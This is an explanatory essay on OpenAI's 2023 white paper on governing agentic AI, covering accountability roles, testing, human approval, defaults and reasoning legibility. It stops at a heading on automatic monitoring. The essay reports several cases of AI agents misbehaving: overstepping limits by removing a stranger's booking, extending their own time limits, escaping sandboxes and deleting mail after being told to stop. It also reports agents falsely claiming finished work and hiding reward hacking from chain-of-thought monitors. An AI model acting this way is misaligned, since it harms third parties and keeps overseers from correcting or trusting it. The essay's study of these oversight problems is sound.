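# OpenAI's December 2023 white paper "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems"

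## What the paper defines and the accountability problem it addresses

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* is a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023. Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage led the writing, with thirteen co-authors. The paper defines agentic AI systems as those that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. If a user asked such a system for help baking a chocolate cake tonight, it would work out the ingredients, find vendors and have everything delivered with a printed recipe. The paper also identifies the people and companies responsible for these systems and offers seven practices for keeping them safe and accountable.

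A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, and the Assistants API, which lets outside developers build applications that use OpenAI's models and tools. That same November, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework (Beta), which set out how it would track catastrophic risks from its own models and adopted rules for the company, such as not deploying any model whose risk stays above "medium" after safeguards. The white paper, by contrast, is not binding on anyone, including OpenAI. It came from the policy research team, which Shavit (2024) described as "kind of like a think tank within a broader organization" in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, an April 2024 talk to the OpenAI Forum.

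### A matter of degree

Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between an "agent" and a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which could already complete a limited range of real-world tasks. So they defined agenticness as a matter of degree: how far a system can achieve complex goals and adapt as it goes, in complicated settings and with little direct supervision. They split it into four components.

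| Component | What it asks | More agentic | Less agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard would the goal be for a human, and how wide a range of goals can the system reach? | A system that answers analytical questions in both programming and law | A classifier that only labels a text as one or the other |
| Environmental complexity | How many domains, stakeholders and outside tools does the setting involve, and over how long a time? | A system that plays any board game expertly | A system that plays only chess |
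| Adaptability | How well does the system cope with the unexpected? | A human customer-service representative | An automated service that follows fixed rules |
| Independent execution | How far can the system reliably reach its goals with little human intervention? | A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself in certain circumstances | A traditional car |

Developers can raise a system's score on one component at a time. For example, letting a language model run code helps with independent execution, and letting it browse the web helps with adaptability. Early results were modest. Shavit's favourite example in the April talk was an agent told to optimise its own code. It created a new agent with the same instruction, which did the same in turn, and none of the agents optimised any code.

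Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, from moral patienthood (being the kind of thing whose welfare matters morally) and from human-like appearance or manner. A system doesn't need a body to be agentic, and many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. They also assume that humans set an agentic system's goals.

The paper also distinguishes agenticness from performance and generality, but this separation is hard to maintain. Goal complexity partly measures how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, and the board-game example depends only on breadth. The definition also has no rule for combining its components. A level 3 car needs little supervision but serves a very narrow set of goals. A system that answers hard questions in two fields may need more supervision but serve a wider set, and the definition gives no way to rank the two.

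The practice of describing systems as more or less agentic came from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, June 2023). The paper lists four characteristics that tend to increase agency: underspecification (the operator gives a goal without saying how to reach it), directness of impact (no human stands between the system and its effects), goal-directedness and long-term planning. For example, someone using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the notes, while a more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. The paper uses the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. It also maintains that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the system, a position that OpenAI's white paper adopts.

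### Objections to the scale

Critics have since attacked this way of talking from two sides. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven legal and policy frameworks and calls it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a level. It directs this criticism at the EU AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, and Singapore's model framework. It doesn't discuss the OpenAI paper, but that paper's definition is open to the same criticism.

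"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" holds that a language model becomes an agent when a programmer wraps it in a loop. The model writes some text, the surrounding program runs that text as a command against an outside service, and the result goes back into the model's input. This cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. On this definition, a system either has the loop or doesn't. The paper argues that regulators who think in levels end up watching the model and miss the places where a developer decides what the agent can do: the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the tool permissions, the sandboxing and the code that runs the loop.

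The loop is probably a better test than anything in the white paper for whether a product needs rules for agents. But systems that meet this test still differ in degree. A loop that can only read web pages and a loop that can move money both meet it, and few people would want the same precautions for both. Osmond and Jego call a small, older model "highly agentic" once it sits in a loop with write access to a database, which implies a scale. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a threshold with a scale. A system must at minimum have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements then fall on a spectrum of five dimensions, which Bent based partly on OpenAI's four.

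In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle dispute the premise that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, and that the attribution makes no sense without an expectation that the agent can answer for its conduct. On this view, talk of a model's "increasing" agency is nonsensical. They single out OpenAI's term "agenticness" as emblematic of the mistake. They also see an incentive for companies to use such language, since a company that persuades the public its models are agents may later deflect blame onto them.

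This criticism may well be right as a warning about incentives, but it is weaker as an objection to the white paper, which explicitly refuses to let an AI system be the only party that answers for a harm. The paper also allows for social setting, though only in a footnote. When an agent makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the doctor if it is used in a hospital, and more on the app developer if it is a consumer product. But the definition of agenticness leaves out the setting, so a score for agenticness won't tell a hospital what it needs to know. *Lost in Definition*, a brief on defence governance from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, turns the relational view into questions a buyer can ask: where the system sits in a workflow, what it may start without human approval, and who is responsible when it acts.

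Shavit and colleagues had anticipated disputes of this kind. They acknowledged that people define agency in many ways, but judged that many or all of their practices apply across many of those definitions. That seems plausible, since asking a human to approve a large payment is sensible whether the system making it is called an agent, a loop or a program. But it doesn't settle who has to follow the practices. A law that attaches duties to "agentic AI systems" needs a threshold, and the white paper doesn't give one. OpenAI did set thresholds for a related property, "model autonomy", in its framework of 18 December. The grades run from low, where a model takes single actions on explicit instruction, to critical, where it could, for example, survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. A model's grade determines whether the company may deploy it or develop it further.

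Much later work still treats agenticness as a spectrum. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) adopts OpenAI's definition as a useful one and treats its dimensions as matters of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list the white paper among seven key accounts of AI agents. They grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which OpenAI had tried to leave out. They also draw a profile for each system instead of computing a total, which avoids the problem of adding up the dimensions. *Nature* published their framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. That same month, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) still used OpenAI's components, alongside those of Chan and colleagues, to describe what an agentic system does. However, Inria Chile's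 June 2026 policy paper, *Agentic AI*, found no single broadly accepted definition.

### Three parties and a plane ticket

The white paper divides the people behind an agent into three main parties. The model developer trains the AI model that powers the agent. The system deployer builds and runs the system around the model, including its instructions, tools and interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goals.

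"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" uses a scheduling assistant built on the Assistants API to illustrate who fills each role. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It also runs the model and connects it to tools, while an outside company writes the system prompt, builds the interface and supplies an email template for invitations, so the two share the role of system deployer. The user is the customer who opens a session and lists the scheduling requirements. If the outside company had also trained GPT-4 further on its own data, it might share the model developer's responsibilities. The paper occasionally mentions two other parties, the compute provider, which operates the chips, and third parties that deal with the agent.

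In this example, OpenAI holds one role alone and shares another. Shavit and colleagues say it is important to ask how companies should divide the duties of a shared role, but they place the question outside the paper's scope. That question would probably come up first in any dispute between OpenAI and a company building on its platform.

The roles start to matter once something goes wrong. In the paper's main example, a user who is not in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have prevented this:

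- The model developer could have made the model more reliable and improved its user-alignment, the tendency to follow the goals its user specifies.
- The system deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval.
- The user could have declined to give purchasing authority to a system with a reputation for mistakes.
- The airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase.

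Since each of them could have acted, each can blame the others, and the blame may even fall on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent the loss. Shavit retold the story in April 2024 with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket. He said that when everybody could have done something differently, perhaps nobody in particular feels responsible, and then nobody has a reason to fix the problem.

### From shared blame to agreed precautions

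"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" argues that at least one human entity, meaning a person, company or other legal entity, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agentic AI system causes. The AI system itself does not count. Drawing on the economics of tort law, the paper treats accountability as an incentive to make harms rarer and less severe as efficiently as possible, which requires someone who can act on that incentive. To identify the right entity after a harm, society has to agree beforehand on what each party should do. The paper calls these precautions baseline best practices, which every prudent developer, deployer and user is expected to follow. One can then ask who departed from them in a way that let the harm happen. For example, if an agent bought an unwanted plane ticket because the deployer had left out a baseline requirement for approval of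 large purchases, the deployer would be accountable.

Shavit and colleagues say that no developer can guarantee how a model will behave, so the agent could buy the ticket even if everyone follows the baseline. In that case, their principle requires an accountable party, but nobody is at fault under their test. Legal systems address this problem with strict liability, under which someone pays regardless of fault. Shavit and colleagues neither adopt nor reject that approach. They say they do not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability, and they mention more radical schemes, such as legal personhood for agents combined with mandatory insurance, only in passing.

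Other institutions could use the white paper's practices in their own rules. A regulator could require them, an insurer could make them a condition of cover, and a company could write them into its terms of use. A court could consult them when deciding how much care a developer or deployer owed. The white paper keeps its own term separate from the legal "standard of care" so that it can inform legislation as well as judgments. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal for insurance, which is to measure how much agency an agent has from its model's internal states and price the risk accordingly. Premiums would then depend on the agent's measured agency, whatever precautions the customer had taken.

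Shavit cited a case against Air Canada as a real example. The airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The passenger relied on it when booking, could not get the refund, and sued. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost. The outcome fits the minimum that "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls for, which is that some human party must answer for what the software does. The case tests little beyond that minimum, because the chatbot only gave information and the passenger faced a single company that had deployed it, so nobody had to divide the fault between a model developer and a deployer. Shavit expected norms to grow gradually out of such cases, though he thought that leaving the matter to judges was "not a great approach".

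A case reported in 2026 is closer to the cheesecake example. In a newsletter, Holistic AI (2026), an AI governance company, described an Australian man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Nobody had told it to remove anyone, but it tested the weakness on the first person in line. That person lost the reservation, the user gained a place, and the agent could not reverse the change. The model's developer, the agent's deployer, the user and the people who ran the booking system could all arguably have prevented this. Here the loss fell on a stranger who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The roles are also blurred because the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. If the man set it up himself, he was both deployer and user.

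### Harms without a culprit

The harms discussed so far are direct ones, where one agent does damage and someone can look for the lapse behind it. Shavit and colleagues also call agenticness an "impact multiplier", meaning that as systems become more agentic, the effects people expect from AI in general will come sooner and be more frequent and more pronounced. They list four indirect impacts that result from many agents together, and expect best practices to only partly address these.

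The first problem is the race to adopt agents. For example, coding agents might write software quickly but occasionally leave a serious security flaw in it. A firm that suspects its competitor of using them without supervision may feel it has to do the same or lose customers. Every firm then ends up with vulnerable code, though each would have preferred to go slower. Because the agents do well on average, a company under pressure can miss or ignore the rare failures. A common baseline could help by holding rivals to the same pace, but only if somebody enforced it.

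An agent may displace a clerk even if it does the work perfectly and everyone follows good practice. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" anticipates that agents will expose more jobs to automation than earlier AI did, because they can gather context and adapt to conditions that older systems could not handle, but it does not forecast the net effect. Workers may become more productive or learn new skills, or their existing skills may no longer be scarce. Small firms may gain access to expertise they could never afford, while large firms can afford to run more agents.

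The third impact is a shift in the balance between attack and defence. Humans can monitor computer networks partly because attackers are also human, and their number limits the volume of attacks. If agents automate much of the attacker's work and monitoring proves harder to automate, networks become less secure. If monitoring and response become cheaper than new attacks, defenders benefit. The authors don't predict which will happen, but they recommend investing in technologies that favour defence.

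Correlated failures, the last of the four, happen when many systems fail at the same time or in the same way. Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so a malicious prompt that corrupts one often works on others. The paper gives the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a small staff to handle those failures. If the company receives 10,000 applications a day, the staff can expect about 100 failures. As long as these are independent of one another, the daily number will hardly ever exceed 130, so a team that can handle 130 cases a day is large enough.

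Then a shared fault takes down all the chatbots. The same team faces 10,000 cases, a hundred times its usual load, and loan approvals stop. One such day in every thousand raises the average failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%, so the risk would have been almost impossible to see in the average. An employee who wanted to keep more loan officers in reserve would have to justify the cost by citing an event that perhaps nobody at the company had ever seen. Shavit and colleagues add that, in the longer run, people may lose the skills that such a reserve depends on once agents have taken over the work entirely.

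## Testing, approval and default behaviour

The white paper's seven practices deal mainly with direct harms, and the first three limit what an agent does. A deployer or user tests whether the agent suits the task, a person approves its most consequential actions, and the model developer trains it to act cautiously when its instructions don't cover a situation. Shavit and colleagues intend the practices to overlap, so that if one fails to prevent a problem, another can.

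### Testing an agent for its task

Under the first practice, the system deployer or the user should check, before relying on an agent, that it can do the intended task reliably in likely conditions. If the stakes are low and reliability matters less, the interface should at least give the user the right expectations.

An agent may need to take many correct actions in a row, so even rare mistakes at each step can make overall failure likely. The white paper gives no numbers for this, but suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps fail independently. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

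The steps in a real task are rarely independent, so an agent's success rate on whole tasks can be much higher or lower than it would be if they were. An agent that misread 1% of its tasks, got every step of those wrong and made no other errors would average 99% reliability per step and complete 99% of its tasks. An agent that made exactly one fatal mistake in every 100-step task would also be 99% reliable per step, but it would never complete a task. Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent with 99% reliability per step caught nine in ten of its errors in time, its effective reliability would be 99.9%.

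Shavit and colleagues describe how one early deployer tested a GPT-4-based agent that troubleshoots problems on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The deployer divided the work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and evaluated each separately. Listing every subtask may be too difficult in a more complicated setting, so the paper suggests starting with high-risk actions such as payments. An agent that does well on each subtask may still fail to chain them together reliably. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions, real or simulated, as close as possible to those of actual use. Even then, testers will miss rare events that nobody anticipated, a problem that has slowed the deployment of self-driving cars.

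The evaluation group METR measures whole tasks by how long they would take a human. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. This estimate is useful for comparing models, but a deployer deciding whether an agent may handle payments needs to know which tasks it can complete 99% or 99.9% of the time.

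An agent can also pass a test of the whole task despite doing the work wrongly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the benchmark marked it correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its result.

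The same laboratory debated how much help to put in the prompt. If a detailed prompt supplies most of the scientific method, a deployer can learn little from a good score about how the agent will perform for users who write two-sentence prompts.

Users have the same problem when they rely on an agent's own report of its work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

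Shavit and colleagues also want developers and deployers to test how much harm an agent could do, whether by accident or by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. They leave open which tests each party should run and how much testing is enough. They also ask when a user who operates an agent outside its intended conditions becomes responsible for the consequences.

### Human approval

The white paper advises deployers and users to rely more on other practices, such as human approval, while testing remains immature. Some decisions, such as making a large, irreversible payment, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. The deployer therefore makes the agent stop until the user authorises the action, an arrangement known as a human in the loop.

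Approval works only if users understand what they are approving. Shavit and colleagues expect the deployer to give users enough context, and they recognise that the more decisions a user has to approve, the less thought each one gets. They fear that approval will become a "rubber stamp" and ask whether minimum review times might help.

Later evidence supports this fear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal prompts. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused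 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The fall in refusals during longer sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The participants fell into three groups:

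- Thirty-four people had to approve every action. They allowed 40% of the unrequested ones, and 11 of them let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass.
- Forty-four people saw only ten prompts, because a model had already let the other actions through. They allowed 46% of the unrequested actions.
- Thirty-five people wrote rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

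Fewer prompts did not make people more discerning in Yan's study, so cutting the number of approvals may not be enough to make each one meaningful. But the study was small, the money was imaginary, and 18 actions are too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group alone, so the comparison with that group is not fully randomised.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts can leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user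 needs may not be in the action itself. Sending a file, for instance, is harmless unless an earlier step put confidential data into it.

People do object when they have something concrete to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but a plan at least shows the user what the agent is trying to do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a check to fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the mistake while feeling highly confident.

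Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported none. The figures are self-reported, and the survey cannot show what causes these habits.

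Experienced users often stop approving each step. The Decoder reported an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be sensible for code that a developer can restore, but an interruption may come too late for the irreversible payment that the white paper discusses.

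Some platforms now let reviewers do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who can change the action's details or add missing context before it goes ahead. The paper also warns that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests or give them harmless-looking summaries.

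### Who is responsible for a careless approval

Passi and Singh object to treating the user as the safety mechanism. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can do, see what it is doing and can control its behaviour. In their experience, the companies that build agents add approval prompts and pause buttons but neglect the knowledge and visibility that would make these useful. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh contrast this with a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

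A user in this position risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others helped cause. The white paper and its critics largely agree about this problem. The white paper cites the same work by Elish in its own warning about misplaced blame, and it makes the deployer responsible for ensuring that users understand what they approve.

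The white paper is weaker on who is at fault after a bad approval. It assigns fault to whoever departed from the agreed precautions. If the baseline requires only that a deployer ask before a large purchase, a deployer that shows a cryptic prompt has complied, and the user who clicks "approve" appears to be at fault. Yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A better baseline would require deployers to show that real users catch bad requests. The white paper leaves room for this, since it lists how to evaluate human oversight among its open questions. But it also acknowledges in a footnote that a human in the loop can serve to assign liability, which is the use that Passi and Singh fear.

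Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want organisations that adopt agents to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop a process. They call these organisations "deployers", whereas the white paper uses that word for whoever builds and runs the system. The white paper has no separate role for an employer that gives its staff another company's agent. This is a gap in its division of duties, because the employer may decide how many approvals staff must get through in a day. Passi and Singh's advice to organisations is less help to people using an agent at home, who have no employer to train them. The fieldwork centres on one laboratory, so it shows how supervision fails but not how often.

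### Bans, time-outs and sandboxes

An outright ban on an action doesn't depend on the user's attention. Shavit and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it may be prudent to prevent agents from controlling weapons. The model developer can build a restriction into the model, the deployer can write it into the surrounding software, and the user can set further limits. Deployers can also make an agent stop periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises it. All of these limits make the agent less useful, and Shavit and colleagues say deployers must take this into account.

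A capable agent may find a way around a restriction that its developer never trained it to follow. In the white paper's example, an agent forbidden to take an action emails a person and persuades them to take it instead. Time-outs have a similar weakness. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, in 2024, some experiments ran over their time limit and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

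Sometimes an agent oversteps only because it is trying to finish its job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. Practitioners in the study also described agents that stayed inside their assigned workspace but did more than anyone had asked. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says its automatic check blocked the attempt.

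To contain such behaviour, the white paper recommends restricting an agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The authors warn that existing sandboxes might not hold highly capable agents, and ask how anyone could test a sandbox without risking a real escape. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported another escape in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls.

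Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Even so, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, argues for running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He accepts that Anthropic's automatic check is better than constant human approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

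### Default behaviours

The third practice, which falls mainly to the model developer, is to set how an agent behaves when it has no specific instructions. A user who wants help with a cake will not describe all their preferences first. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest giving agents common-sense assumptions, such as that users would prefer the agent not to spend their money. They also suggest that agents choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. They say users should often be able to override these defaults.

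A default against spending might have prevented the unwanted plane ticket to Japan. But the user had asked the agent to buy supplies, so the agent would have to understand that the request overrides the default for cream cheese but not for air travel. That requires judging what the user meant, and the agent bought the ticket because it misjudged that.

The white paper recommends training or prompting agents to recognise when they are uncertain about the user's goals and to ask for clarification, especially when the answer would change what they do. In the Anthropic study that The Decoder reported, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers wanted an agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and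 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

Frequent questions make an agent tedious to use, and users who get too many may answer them as carelessly as they approve permission prompts. Questions can also require people to reveal private information. An agent that knows more about its users won't necessarily serve them well. Shavit and colleagues cite research in which models flattered users by repeating their apparent beliefs, even false ones.

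An agent may also fail to follow its defaults. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it carried on when she told it to stop. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. In three set-ups, the agent had to open a page that contained a fact about a person, and this fact made the next action harmful. A DeepSeek model received the page in every run, yet between 39% and 87% of runs ended in the harmful action, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an email that the agents didn't need to open for the task, they almost never opened it, and more than 90% of runs ended in the harmful action. Agents opened the email in only nine runs, and in eight of those they stopped. Having agents look for such information by default might therefore help, though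 it would make them slower and give them more private material to read.

The white paper's examples of defaults mostly protect the user and offer less protection to third parties, such as the stranger who lost a gym place to another man's agent. The authors say it may be important for agents to refuse to carry out harm that a user intends, but they don't specify which harms. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the authors, proposed a firmer standard in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper he wrote with three others. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even on the user's orders. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on agents without having to give them rights.

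This goes further than the white paper, which relies on holding a human accountable for the harm. O'Keefe and his co-authors think that is not enough, particularly when the user is a government. Governments have always needed officials to carry out their orders, and those officials might refuse an unlawful one. An obedient agent would remove that check.

The law is a standard that neither the developer nor the user invented, which helps most when the user wants something harmful. Obeying it would not have prevented the plane ticket purchase, which was legal, so agents would still need ordinary defaults. An agent also has to notice the facts that make an action illegal, and the agents in *SEAM* often failed to look for relevant facts or went ahead after receiving them.

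## Legibility, monitoring, identification and shutdown

Testing, approval and default behaviour mostly take effect before an agent acts. The white paper's other four practices concern how people can see what a running agent is doing, find out who is behind it and stop it.

### Reasoning and action logs

Under the fourth practice, legibility, the system deployer shows users what their agent does and why. Most agents built on language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A user who reads it may notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal. For instance, someone who asked for cheesecake supplies might see a plan to fly to Japan before the agent buys the ticket. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers also show what the agent receives from its tools and from other agents, which could help users spot an outsider trying to manipulate the agent.

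The paper also recommends a ledger of the agent's actions. The agent doesn't have to wait for anyone to read it, so a ledger can cover many more actions than approval can. But users may see a mistake only after it has happened, so the paper says these actions should be easier to reverse than the ones that need approval. Another advantage, which the paper doesn't mention, is that the deployer's software can record each action, so the record doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own work.

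Shavit and colleagues warned against relying fully on chains of thought. Early research had found that models sometimes don't use their written reasoning to reach an answer, so reading it could give users a false sense of security. Agents were also starting to produce thousands of words per action, more than users might be able to keep up with. Future systems might also perform better if they reasoned in a compressed form that people can't read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve these problems, because it will probably make up a justification.

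In his April 2024 talk, Shavit added that users would need summaries of long reasoning, and that a summary might hide something important. Summaries have since become common. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what AI companies let their customers see, in May 2026 OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but left the reasoning out by default for some models, including Fable and Mythos. The white paper asks whether deployers should have to show users an agent's "internal monologue". A deployer that builds on another company's model can't show reasoning that the developer withholds, so the requirement would have to apply to the developer too.

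### How much the reasoning still reveals

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They accepted that some misbehaviour would escape notice, as it does with every known method of oversight. They urged developers to consider how their own decisions might make reasoning less informative.

Google has since described a case of this. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that score well in training without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the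 run, but the hacking itself did not decline, and features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone looking for open admissions in the reasoning would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine at first, and more than one in three later. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

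Avoiding that mistake may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what their reasoning contains. Models needed written reasoning less as they got better at predicting text in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Better pretraining is also one of the main ways to make a model more capable, so a developer can't easily give it up to keep the reasoning readable.

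The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same trend in the models it tests before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

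In one test, the institute used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without instructions, so the tests show that models could hide more than before, but not that they usually do. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor.

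Some evidence also supports the white paper's worry about unreadable reasoning. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, reports findings by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety. In the reasoning of frontier models, words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more frequent during training than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that these words roughly keep their usual meaning about a third of the time, and that otherwise nobody can be sure what they mean. He thinks this happens because nothing in training pushes a model to reason in standard English.

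Developers can miss such changes if they don't measure them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but the benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when Google released the model. The 2025 paper had asked developers to report how far people could monitor their models, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of its authors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a fuller set of measurements. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and gives each an indicator, so that the earliest failure shows where monitoring broke down. Deployers could use these measurements to decide how much to rely on a model's reasoning.

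### Automatic monitoring

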